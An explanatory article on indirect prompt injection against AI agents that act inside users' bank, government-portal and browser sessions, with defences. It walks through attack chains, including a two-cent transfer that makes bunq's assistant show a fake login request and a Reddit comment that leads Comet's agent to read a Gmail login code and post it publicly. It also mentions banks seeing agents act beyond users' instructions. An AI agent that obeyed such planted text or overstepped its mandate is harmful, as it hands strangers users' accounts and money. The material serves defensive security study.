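# Malicious Text in Government and Bank Portals Aimed at AI Agents That Hold a User's Credentials

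## How an AI agent uses a person's account, and how text can redirect it

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out tasks. It can click, send messages and make payments as well as answer questions. Some people now let agents work inside their online accounts, to check a balance or pay a bill. In a bank or government portal, an agent reads a lot of text that neither its user nor its developer wrote, such as payment references, uploaded documents and messages. Security researchers call this untrusted content. If a stranger has put an instruction in that text and the agent follows it, the agent uses its user's account for the stranger's purposes. This attack, known as indirect prompt injection, doesn't require a stolen password or a flaw in the bank's software.

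Like a chatbot, an AI agent can mislead its user, but it can also change things outside the conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of a task over many turns, plans a sequence of actions, and acts through tools. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as "list transactions", "open this page" or "send payment".

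### From request to action

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of six steps. The model first receives standing rules from the developer and a task from the user. It may then fetch background material from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. Next it produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the values to use. Ordinary software runs the call. The result is added to everything the model has read so far, and the loop starts again.

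Suppose a landlord asks an agent whether this month's rent has arrived. The agent calls the tool that lists recent transactions and gets a table of dates, amounts, and the reference each payer typed. The bank's systems produced the dates and amounts, but anyone who sent the landlord a penny could have written one of the references. The whole table goes into the model's context, and the agent's next action depends on all of it.

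### Three ways into an account

The crudest way to give an agent access to an account is to give it the password. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news outlet Axios, that large US banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts, generally because the customers had supplied their login details. An agent with the password can do whatever the customer can do after logging in, and most banks' rules forbid this even when the customer consents.

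A second way to give an agent access is to let it use a browser where the user is already logged in, without giving it the password. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a secret string, which the browser attaches to every later request. The site treats those requests as the user's own until the string expires or the user logs out, a period called a session. An agent that operates the user's browser works inside whatever sessions are open. The agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, clicks and types "just as you would", according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). One browser may hold sessions for a bank, a mailbox and a tax office at the same time. OpenAI therefore advises people to run the agent logged out when the task needs no login, or to limit it to the sites the task requires.

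The third way is a token, a credential that the institution issues for limited use. The limits can be narrow, as in ChatGPT's personal finance feature, which connects through Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to apps. When the feature launched in May, Quartz (2026) reported that it could reach accounts at more than 12,000 institutions with read-only access, which means it can see account data but cannot change anything or move money. OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, lists paying bills, making trades and changing account settings among the things the feature cannot do. It adds that these limits apply to this feature and its own connections and do not describe what a separate third-party app can do.

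Read-only access prevents the worst outcome, a payment to a thief, but the agent can still read a planted instruction, which is text that an attacker places for the agent to find. Such an instruction could distort what the agent tells its user. If the agent can also send email or open web pages, the instruction could cause it to leak account data that way.

In all these arrangements, the user hands over delegated authority, the power to act in the user's name. This authority often allows far more than the user intended. A person who shares a password to have one bill paid has also made every other payment from the account possible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes this gap using an old distinction in computer security between authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and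 authorisation, which determines whether that party may do this particular thing. An agent with a valid login always passes authentication, and many sites do little to check authorisation after that because they are built on the assumption that logged-in customers intend whatever they click. The review proposes checking, at each tool call, whose authority the agent is using and for what task, as well as which credential it holds.

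### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. The developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email all arrive in that sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the user's words more weight than the contents of a document. Both measures help, but nothing in the sequence reliably records who wrote each part. The markers are themselves text, and the training only makes the model more likely to favor the user's words, so an attacker can look for ways around it.

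Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of prompt injection by someone other than the user. Until then, people had mostly pictured prompt injection as a user typing tricks into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues placed instructions in material that a system would later retrieve, and showed that these could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. They also classified the possible harms, including data theft, fraud, false summaries and the spread of malicious text from one user's system to the next. Few of the systems they studied could do much on a user's behalf, so the paper's warnings about assistants that read mail, hold personal data and send messages were mostly forecasts in early 2023.

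The underlying weakness is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

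Nobody had broken in, and every component had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the customer, with no way to show which it was using for a given file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved this, because other files were also sensitive and some customers had good reason to write in that directory. Hardy favours a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A customer who could not open the billing file would then have been unable to pass the compiler a usable reference to it.

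An agent with access to a bank account is a deputy in the same position. It holds the customer's authority and reads text written by strangers, and it can use that authority to act on the text. *Delegation Without Trust*, a 2026 paper on multi-agent systems, describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The parallel is imperfect because an agent can go wrong a step earlier, by mistaking data for a request, while the compiler only used the wrong permission and never mistook a file name for a command.

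Programmers also tend to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. SQL is the language in which websites query their databases. If a careless site builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and get the database to run it. David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, in which they fix the command in advance and supply the visitor's text separately, as a value that the database engine never interprets as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Developers use filters, special training and markers around the data to help it tell data from instructions, but the underlying technology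 does not make that distinction. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

The piece recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting the damage it can do. Designers should assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can call, and should constrain those tools with ordinary, predictable software. The piece also quotes a rule of thumb that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Privilege separation, covered in a later section, builds a system around a similar idea. Two weeks later, OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in people trusting its browser agent, took a similarly pessimistic view of the attack, calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and comparing it with scams aimed at people.

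### An invoice, worked through

Suppose an agent has access to a user's mailbox and bank account. A plumber has emailed an invoice for £240, and the user asks the agent to pay it. The agent finds the email, opens the attachment, reads the payee, account number and amount, then fills in and submits the bank's payment form. Now suppose an attacker has inserted text into the material the agent reads along the way.

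Malicious text in a portal might lead the agent to do something the user didn't ask for, such as changing the contact details on the account or forwarding a bank statement. This is a changed action. If the user asked for a payment, the record shows a different operation or an extra one, which software can detect by comparing the agent's actions with the request.

The text might instead lead the agent to pay £240 to a different account. This is a changed parameter, meaning the agent takes the right action but with the wrong payee or amount. The record shows one payment of £240, the amount the user asked the agent to pay. Even human confirmation, which requires a person to approve the action first, helps only if that person notices the wrong account number.

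Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, tested changed parameters on their own. They wrote 144 pairs of cases for simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools, each pair consisting of the same task with and without the attacker's content. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's value turned up in a tool call that the agent executed. With no defence in place this happened in 93% of cases for Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and in 58% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Neither comes close to the strongest models of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current product would fail. The results for defences are more instructive. Of the seven existing ones that the team tried, six left the rate on the Qwen model between 40% and 79%. (The exception was CaMeL, a form of privilege separation.)

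The invoice shows why this is hard. The agent has to use its text, because the amount appears nowhere else. An attacker may not need to write an instruction, since a filter that searches for commands would miss a false account number stated as fact. Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that the test should be whether a source has the authority to set a particular value in the current task. An invoice may set the amount, while the account number should perhaps come from the user's saved payees. If the user says "pay the account printed on the invoice", the invoice may set the account number too. A defence they built on this principle cut the attack success rate on the Qwen model to 9%, while the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 90% to 83%.

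Related evidence suggests that an agent's resistance to crude diversions is a poor guide to its resistance to small alterations. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that must write a workshop announcement from planning notes. An attacker who adds text to the notes could try to make the assistant abandon the announcement, or just change the starting time from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. Across seven models, with three attempts allowed per task, attacks that aimed at outcomes close to the legitimate one succeeded more often than attacks with a fixed goal. One of the widest gaps was in a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Fixed-goal attacks succeeded against it on 3.2% of tasks, while attacks seeking a plausible but incorrect answer succeeded on 36.7%. Many of these tasks involved written answers, where a wrong time is embarrassing,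 but a similar error in a payment form would lose the user money.

### Where the text gets in

An attacker has to put the text somewhere the agent will read it, and the documented cases involve four such places.

Fields inside the portal are the least obvious source of hostile text. A bank's real transaction page, loaded from the right address over a secure connection, displays words that outsiders typed into a payment reference. A government service likewise shows its staff, or an agent working for them, what applicants wrote in a free-text box. Surapani and colleagues point out that a tool can be both something the agent needs permission to use and a source of hostile text. Confirming that a site is genuine therefore doesn't establish that any particular sentence on it is safe.

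Text aimed at an AI agent can also appear in any document a person uploads or attaches, such as an invoice, application form or CV. David C describes a job applicant whose CV contains a line asking the recruiter's screening software to approve the application.

An attacker needs only an email address to reach a user's inbox. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to summarize unread email, and one of the messages tries to get the agent to forward tax documents to an outsider. The user never opens the message and has no reason to know it exists.

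The last way malicious text can reach an agent is through a third-party web page. An agent that leaves the portal to look up a company's address or compare prices reads whatever is on the pages it visits. If it is using a logged-in browser, the user's sessions stay open while it reads. The attacker does not need to know who the victim is and only needs some agent to visit the page eventually.

### Two problems that look similar

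In jailbreaking, a user talks a model out of its developer's restrictions to get an answer the developer has tried to prevent. In prompt injection, as OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it, a third party misleads the model and the user is harmed. The techniques can overlap, but the remedies differ. A user who jailbreaks an agent in their own bank account gains no new power over the money, whereas an outsider whose text redirects the agent gains the use of someone else's login.

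Agents can also exceed their instructions without an attacker, by misreading a request or taking a step nobody asked for. Mills reports that some banks had tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Mills does not trace any of this behaviour to planted text, so it is not evidence of injection. Banks may be unable to distinguish an agent's own errors from injection, since Mills's sources say many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity in an account reflects the user's wishes.

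## Planted text in bank transfers and invoices: two bank assistants in 2026

A bank that builds its own assistant knows which software is acting in a customer's account, but the assistant still reads text from outsiders. In 2026, two security firms used such text to attack assistants that banks offer their customers. In both cases the hostile text was in the bank's systems, either in the description of an incoming transfer or in an invoice the customer had uploaded.

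Anyone who knows an account number can write to the account's owner in a transfer description. People misused this before banks had AI assistants. In 2020 Australia's Commonwealth Bank noticed disturbing messages in the account of a customer experiencing domestic violence, and looked for more. It found that over three months more than 8,000 of its customers had received several small deposits, often of less than a dollar, with potentially abusive messages in the descriptions (Commonwealth Bank, 2020). The bank began blocking payments that contained abusive words, and by 2023 its filter had stopped nearly a million of them (Commonwealth Bank, 2023). But iTnews' *CBA turns to machine learning to combat abusive messaging* described the filter as too easy to get around. The bank added a machine-learning model that looks for subtler abuse and finds more than 1,500 cases a year. Text aimed at an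 AI assistant is even harder to filter, because it need not contain an offensive word.

### A two-cent transfer at bunq

bunq is a Dutch online bank with about 20 million users. Its assistant, Finn, works inside the banking app and handles around 97% of support activity, according to bunq (2025). The question customers ask it most often is "How much did I spend on groceries this month?" To answer that, Finn has to look through the customer's transactions.

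*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker only had to send a customer €0.02 with an instruction planted in the transfer description. The attacker needed no malware, no access to the customer's phone and no conversation with the customer. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, a security company that had tested Finn, bunq's AI assistant, and helped bunq secure it.

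When the customer asked Finn a routine question about recent transactions, Finn fetched the records, including the attacker's transfer, and passed them to the language model along with the question. The model followed the planted instruction. Its reply included a false request for the customer to authenticate again, presented as coming from the bank.

This message came from the bank's own assistant in the bank's own app, whereas a phishing email has to imitate a bank. It could also mention real transactions. bunq's *Anti-Fraud Guide* tells customers that bunq asks for private information only through the support chat in its app, and it gives the app's security code as an example of what the bank may ask for there. A careful customer who had learned that rule would have had more reason to trust the false request. The guide also warns that links to addresses other than bunq's own are fraudulent,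 which would have helped.

Finn already had filters meant to catch prompt injection. Vissers and Van hamme found that a crude planted instruction was easy to detect, but a more careful one could look much like ordinary transaction data. The filters failed because they judged the transaction description by itself, and it became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and account records to write a reply. A later section covers how filters in general perform against attackers who adapt to them.

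Some programmers doubted that the attack mattered much in practice. In June, Vissers posted the case study on Hacker News, a discussion forum, where one reader objected that the customer would have to receive money from a stranger, ask the assistant about it and then click a link. Vissers agreed in the thread, *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent* (tvissers, 2026), that this was not a one-click account takeover. But the customer did not have to ask about the strange transfer, because any question that made Finn fetch recent transactions could also make it read the planted text. Customers ask Finn such questions all the time.

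Another reader pointed out that a bank transfer identifies its sender. That is a deterrent unless the thief is using someone else's account. Vissers and Van hamme published a single demonstration without a success rate, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

They discussed four kinds of remedy with bunq:

- keeping transaction fields away from the model when it does not need them
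- separating data clearly from instructions
- restricting links to outside sites
- monitoring the assistant for unusual output

Vissers and Van hamme write that they and bunq then confirmed that the bank's changes had resolved the flaw. They do not say which of the four measures bunq adopted, so another bank with the same problem can consider all four but cannot tell from this case which worked. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained about the omission in the Hacker News discussion.

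The day after the discussion began, readers found that the link to the case study led to Blue41's home page. A later version from Blue41 describes the same case but refers to "a leading European bank" instead of naming bunq, without giving a reason.

The demonstration changed only what the assistant told the customer. It did not move money, and Vissers and Van hamme do not list the tools Finn could use when they tested it, so the test does not show that a two-cent transfer could have emptied an account. It also shows little about any particular language model, because Finn uses Anthropic's Claude models but bunq has software for switching between models from different providers, according to Anthropic's *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude*.

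However, Finn's powers have been growing. Silicon Canals reported that customers could upload receipts and other documents, and Finn would use them to fill in invoice details and set up payments. Benjamin Kleppe, who leads machine-learning engineering at bunq, told The Stack in 2026 that the bank had excluded certain actions from an earlier version to keep users safe. The bank has since built the assistant into its core systems. Kleppe said Finn can now carry out actions in a customer's name and "can authenticate as you whilst you are talking to it". The Stack produced the article in partnership with Amazon Web Services, which supplies bunq's computing. The same planted instruction would be more serious in an assistant with those powers, unless something outside the model limited what it could do.

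### Code that ran in the customer's session

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026), published on 10 August, describes the second case. The firm was trying out a new assistant at its own business bank, which it does not name. The assistant could look up transactions and add beneficiaries (saved payees). Within two minutes of starting to use it, a tester got it to produce a reply containing code, which the bank's web page then ran.

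This is an old flaw called cross-site scripting, or XSS. A web page contains text for the browser to display and code for it to run. If a site carelessly inserts an outsider's words into a page, the outsider can supply code instead of text, and the visitor's browser will run it as though the site had written it. Web developers prevent this with output encoding, which converts characters that have a special meaning in page code into a form that the browser only displays. The business bank's page did not consistently encode its assistant's replies.

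Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that in such attacks a language model usually carries the attacker's influence to ordinary software that trusts its output too much, rather than creating the weakness itself. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) uses a hypothetical bank chatbot to explain the same problem and adds that the model may generate the harmful code itself, whereas in a traditional attack the attacker supplies it directly.

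European payment references are short and allow only a limited set of characters, so an attacker would find it very hard to use one to get working code onto an ordinary web page. Once the business bank put a language model between the reference and the page, it could no longer rely on those limits to keep code out, because a model can rewrite what it reads.

The attack therefore worked only if the planted text led the model to include the harmful content in its reply and the page then ran that content as code. The bank's filters blocked some attempts, but the testers found others that got through.

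The testers first typed their requests into the chat themselves, which put only their own session at risk. They then tried two other methods to show that an outsider could put a customer's session at risk.

The first was a PDF invoice. Businesses often receive these from other companies, and a customer might upload one and ask the assistant to add the payee. In the demonstration, the invoice contained the harmful content and planted instructions that steered the assistant's reply. An ordinary request to add the payee was enough to trigger the attack.

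The second was the payment reference. An attacker could place text in the account by sending one-cent transfers, so the customer would not have to upload anything. The evidence for this is weaker, because the user's own prompt in the recorded demonstration repeated some of the instructions. Positive Security did this to avoid sending many test payments from its real account on a live banking system. The recording shows that text from a payment reference could end up as running code. It does not show that a customer's ordinary question would have been enough, although Positive Security says in its summary that asking for a list of the month's transactions would suffice.

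Once running, the code could send requests to the bank as the logged-in customer. The testers' code fetched the user's email address from the bank and sent it to an outside server. The site had no content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load code from and which other sites it may contact. A strict policy could have blocked parts of the attack. Positive Security found no other restriction on what the code could do in the session. The only remaining barrier to emptying the account was multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from the customer's phone. The test code did not attempt a payment, so it is unknown how well this would have protected the account. A later section covers the rules that tie an approval code to a particular payment.

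Bank staff may have been exposed too. During the tests, the bank's system automatically forwarded one conversation to a human support agent. If that agent's screen had handled the assistant's reply the same way, the code might have run in the agent's session. Positive Security did not test this, but SC Media has reported a similar flaw in a Yellow.ai customer-service chatbot that let an attacker steal the session of a human support agent who joined the conversation.

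Positive Security reported the flaw to the bank on 13 July and sent a reminder two days later. The bank acknowledged the report within minutes of the reminder and said about two and a half hours later that the problem should now be fixed. In a quick retest that afternoon, the page seemed to encode every reply. The bank had at first classified the flaw as one that users could exploit only against themselves, and Positive Security had to explain why that was wrong. Transfers and uploaded documents reach the same model as the chat box, but this is easy to miss because the chat box looks like the only way to put text into an assistant.

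### What the two attacks could reach

The bunq attack worked only if the customer believed a false message and acted on it. In the other attack, the customer only had to make an ordinary request to the assistant for the code to run.

The attacks also call for different limits. Neither made the assistant misuse its power to act on the account, which is the danger people usually associate with AI agents. At bunq, the assistant only displayed a message. At the business bank, once the code was running, it used the customer's session directly and did not need the assistant's tools. Removing the assistant's ability to add payees would not have contained the attack. Even a read-only assistant could have exposed the whole session, because the code had whatever access the customer's login gave it.

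Both cases were researchers' demonstrations, and neither report mentions a victim. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents and Positive Security sells security testing, so both have an incentive to choose dramatic examples, although Positive Security was open about the repeated instructions in its weaker demonstration. Positive Security's account is hard for outsiders to check because it does not name the bank.

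Neither firm showed an assistant paying an invoice into the wrong account. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that in *GreyZone*. They ran four automated attack tools against ten open-source agent applications, including a banking assistant that used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. In one scenario, the tools had to make the assistant pay the attacker by planting text in an invoice's fields. Each tool had three runs, with one planted text per run, and all 12 runs failed. The same tools got an email agent to send phishing messages in all 12 of their attempts, so they could produce effective attacks.

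This is mildly reassuring, but 12 runs is a small sample. Zhou and colleagues caution that a failed attack does not show that an agent is secure. In one run they examined in detail, the banking assistant selected the attacker as the payee, then stopped to ask for confirmation.

### Limiting what goes in and what comes out

The most direct defence is to keep text away from the model when the task does not require it. Vissers and Van hamme recommend leaving out transaction descriptions by default. Finn's most popular question, about grocery spending, concerns only outgoing money, so the software could leave out incoming transfers, and a stranger's two-cent transfer would never reach the model. The model would probably still see shop names, which outsiders also write, but becoming a merchant takes more effort than sending a transfer.

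Some questions depend on the transaction description. A landlord with several tenants, for example, may need it to know which of them has paid. Commenters in the Hacker News discussion suggested that the model could choose which transactions to show, while ordinary software inserted the descriptions into the reply, so that the customer would see the text without the model reading it. This works for listing payments, but not when the customer wants the assistant to interpret the descriptions, for example to pick out business meals, because the model then has to read them.

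bunq's current design goes some way in this direction. Kleppe told The Stack that Finn's main model hands certain searches to a sub-agent, a second model with a narrower job. The sub-agent looks through the transactions and returns a short extract. Kleppe described this mainly as a way to reduce costs and improve answers, but it also means that the main model reads much less text from outsiders. It is not a firm barrier, since the sub-agent is itself a language model and could copy a planted instruction into its extract. The section on CaMeL describes a stricter way to divide the work.

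Ordinary software can encode every reply before the page displays it, so output encoding works even if the model has followed a planted instruction. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that developers treat whatever a model produces as untrusted input to the next piece of software. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* applies the same principle to database queries and system commands. Encoding almost fully solves cross-site scripting, provided that the bank encodes replies everywhere it displays them, including saved conversations and the screens of support staff. The business bank could fix its flaw in an afternoon because this part of the problem was old and well understood. Encoding would not have helped at bunq, where the harmful part of the reply was a message for the customer to read.

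Limiting links is more useful against that kind of message. bunq tells its customers that any link outside its own addresses is fraudulent, and software could enforce the same rule by removing all other links from Finn's replies. Customers would lose little, because a bank assistant rarely needs to send people elsewhere. An attacker could still try to make the assistant display a false telephone number, a tactic that bunq's guide lists as common in phishing messages. Blue41 also recommends that assistants not request credentials without additional controls. Such controls would have applied directly to the false request in the demonstration, but they are harder to build than a check of links against a list, because a request for a password can take many forms.

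A bank could also write such rules into the model's standing instructions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this approach on a concert-ticket website they built for the purpose. Its assistant could fetch web addresses, and its instructions told it to refuse any address that was not on an approved list. When users asked directly for forbidden addresses, all seven models tested followed the rule. In a second test, the researchers planted an instruction in a customer review to get around the rule. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted it in all ten trials, but Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, fetched the forbidden page every time. Each model's ten trials took place in a single conversation, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate tests would be. They still support Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's conclusion that a written instruction is a useful precaution but security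 should not depend on it. A check in ordinary software would have blocked the address whichever model the site used.

The remaining defence is to monitor what the assistant does. Blue41 profiles an assistant's normal behaviour, including the data it retrieves, the tools it uses and the form of its replies. It then looks for departures, such as an outside link in a reply that would normally contain only account information. This could catch attacks that no filter recognises in advance. bunq also keeps records, and Kleppe said the bank wants to trace who triggered an agent, which tools it used and whether it changed anything.

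The two-cent transfer attack would have been hard to detect from a record of Finn's actions alone. Finn looked up recent transactions because the customer had asked about them, and only the text of its reply was unusual. A monitor would have to check replies as well as tool calls, and hold back a suspicious reply before the customer saw it. If it only alerted the bank's security team, the customer might already have followed the link. Blue41, which sells this kind of monitoring, gives no figures in its case study for attacks detected or false alarms.

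## Web pages that took over a logged-in browser: Perplexity Comet and later cases

The assistants at bunq and the unnamed business bank each worked inside a single bank, but a browser agent can reach every site where its user is logged in. In August 2025, the browser maker Brave showed that a comment on a public forum could get the agent in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, to give away what a stranger needed to log in as the user.

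### A summary of one page

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe the demonstration. Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, found the flaw while the company was comparing Comet with the agent it was developing for its own browser. A user opens a post on Reddit, a public discussion site, and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page. One of the comments under the post contains planted instructions, and the agent carries them out:

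1. It opens the user's account page at Perplexity and reads the email address there.
2. It starts a new login at Perplexity with that address, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
4. It posts the address and the code on Reddit, as a reply to the comment.

The attacker can then read the reply and log in to Perplexity as the user. The user does nothing after clicking the button, and the attacker doesn't need to run a website.

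Chaikin and Sahib say the flaw arose because Comet passed part of the page to the language model without separating the page's text from the user's request. The demonstration did not involve a bank, and Brave mentions no victims. But the attack depended on access to the user's mailbox, and many services send login codes or password-reset links by email. An agent that can read someone's email may therefore be able to get into accounts that the browser isn't logged in to.

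Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. On 13 August Brave's tests suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw, and Brave published its report a week later. Brave then added a note to the report to say that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and that it had reported the problem again.

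Perplexity disagreed, and its head of communications said the flaw was fixed, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Both statements could be true if Perplexity blocked the sequence in the demonstration but left the agent vulnerable to other instructions of the same kind. Brave's note doesn't describe its later tests, so outsiders can't tell whether this is what happened. Brave competes with Perplexity, although its second report on injection flaws, published in October, covered other AI browsers as well as Comet.

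### Why the same-origin policy did not stop it

Browsers keep sites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. A page's origin is its scheme (http or https), host name and port number, and code on a page from one origin cannot read data that belongs to another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the example of a user with a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in another. The policy prevents the malicious site from reading or changing the bank's page, and from reading the bank's cookies, the stored data that usually includes the session's secret string.

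The same-origin policy restricts what scripts on one site can read from another. It does not stop a person from reading a number in one tab and typing it into another, because browsers are designed on the assumption that the user intends such actions. An agent moves information between sites in the same way. In the Comet demonstration, no script on Reddit accessed Gmail. The agent opened Gmail as the user would have, kept the login code in its context, and typed it into a reply box on Reddit. The user was logged in to both sites, so the browser did not block either visit.

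In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often five browsers with agents carried private data from one site to another, mostly using made-up web pages. All five did so at least some of the time, and not always because of an attacker. If a page embeds another site's content, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box, the agent may copy the embedded site's data into the box.

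Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven browsers in January and February 2026. In four of them (ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet), they found that the separation between sites was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They demonstrated a complete data theft on Atlas, in which a malicious page embedded a second site and the agent copied that site's content into a form that sent it to the attacker. A bank can block this version of the attack by forbidding other sites to embed its pages. That would not have stopped the Comet attack, because the agent visited each site directly.

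The agents in Brave, Microsoft Edge and Firefox were better protected because they could do less. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly cautioned against Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can insert code into the pages it visits. OpenAI declined their report on Atlas, saying it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack.

### Six browsers and a puzzle

In June 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, published a test suggesting that the problem extended beyond Comet's maker. The same web page worked against six products. LayerX named the attack BioShocking, after a video game. The user asked the agent to solve a puzzle on the page. Working through the puzzle led each agent to a code repository that LayerX had set up for the test, where the user was logged in. The agent copied login credentials from a file there and gave them to the page.

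LayerX reported its findings to the makers between October 2025 and January 2026, and lists what happened next:

| Product | Reported | Outcome, according to LayerX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet (Perplexity) | 20 October 2025 | Report closed or ignored |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
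| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension for Chrome (Anthropic) | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

The table is LayerX's account, and its report doesn't include statements from the companies. LayerX doesn't say how many attempts it made or which models the products were running, so the results show that each agent could fail in this way but not how often. The report came out at least five months after the tests.

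In one respect the test was harder to defend against than the Comet attack. The Comet user wanted a summary, so the agent had no good reason to treat anything in a Reddit comment as an order. LayerX's user had told the agent to play a game, which meant following the page's instructions, and these were in plain view. A rule to ignore all instructions on web pages would have prevented the theft, but it would also have prevented the agent from filling in a form or following the steps of a tax return. The agent had to notice that copying credentials out of a private repository did not belong in a game.

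LayerX argues that an agent should ask the user before it reads data from a site where the user is logged in. Most confirmations that browser makers have introduced come later, when the agent is about to buy or send something. Asking before the agent reads would have interrupted the Comet attack at the first step, when the agent opened the Perplexity account page, but it would also interrupt nearly every useful task in a bank account.

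### Limiting which sites an agent can use

Several groups have tried to give agents a rule like the one browsers apply to code. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a strict version, in which the browser keeps a list of every origin whose content the agent has read during a conversation. If the list held one origin, the agent could send requests only to that origin. If it held more, the agent could send no requests at all, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model. Under this rule, Comet's agent could have read the Reddit post but could not then have visited Perplexity or Gmail. The rule would also block ordinary tasks, such as looking up a recipe on one site and ordering the ingredients on another.

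Wang, Chen and colleagues built a milder rule into BrowserOS, an open-source browser. Their system, SOPGuard, labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label when the model rewrites the data. If the agent is about to enter labelled data on a site with a different origin, the browser stops and asks the user. In the team's own tests, SOPGuard prevented all unauthorised transfers, increased running time by 2% to 6%, and left the agent about as good at ordinary tasks as before. In the Comet case, the user would have seen a warning before the agent posted the email address and code to Reddit, and would have had good reason to refuse, having only asked for a summary.

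*SPIDES* (2026), which proposes a different defence, argues that site boundaries should not be the main rule for agents. Many harmless tasks cross them, such as copying a product name from one shop's page to another's, and a browser that asks about each one will interrupt people needlessly. Harm can also occur within one site. In one of the paper's test cases, a direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. A rule about origins permits this because the message and the profile are on the same site. SPIDES also tracks whether the agent has been reading untrusted text.

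This second objection matters a great deal for banks because a transfer description and a payment form are both on the bank's own site. A stranger's instruction in the description could send the agent to the form without crossing any boundary that SOPGuard or the Trail of Bits rule covers.

### Google's design for Chrome

Google published the most detailed plan of any browser maker. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) assumes that the model planning the agent's actions will read hostile text and may be misled by it. Other parts of the browser therefore restrict what that model can do.

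One of these restrictions limits the agent to two lists of sites that Chrome draws up for each task. The agent may only read sites on the first list, but may also click and type on sites on the second. When the planning model proposes a new site, a separate component checks whether the site is relevant to the task. That component does not see web content, so a planted instruction cannot reach it directly. Chrome also withholds from the agent any embedded content that comes from a site on neither list. An agent can leak data by opening a URL that contains the data, so Chrome lets the model open a URL it has composed itself only if that URL is already known and public.

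In the Comet case, the full design would have put Reddit on the list of sites the agent could only read, since a summary requires no typing. The planted comment could still have led the planning model to request access to Gmail, but the agent would have gained access only if the separate component had classified Gmail as relevant to summarising a Reddit post. Even then, the agent could not have posted the reply on Reddit.

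Parker says the first version Google shipped included only part of the design, tracking just the list of sites where the agent may both read and act. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing a few weeks later, found that Chrome's agent could still read embedded content from other sites. With only that list, the agent could probably also have typed on Reddit, and protection against the Comet attack would have depended on keeping it away from the other two sites.

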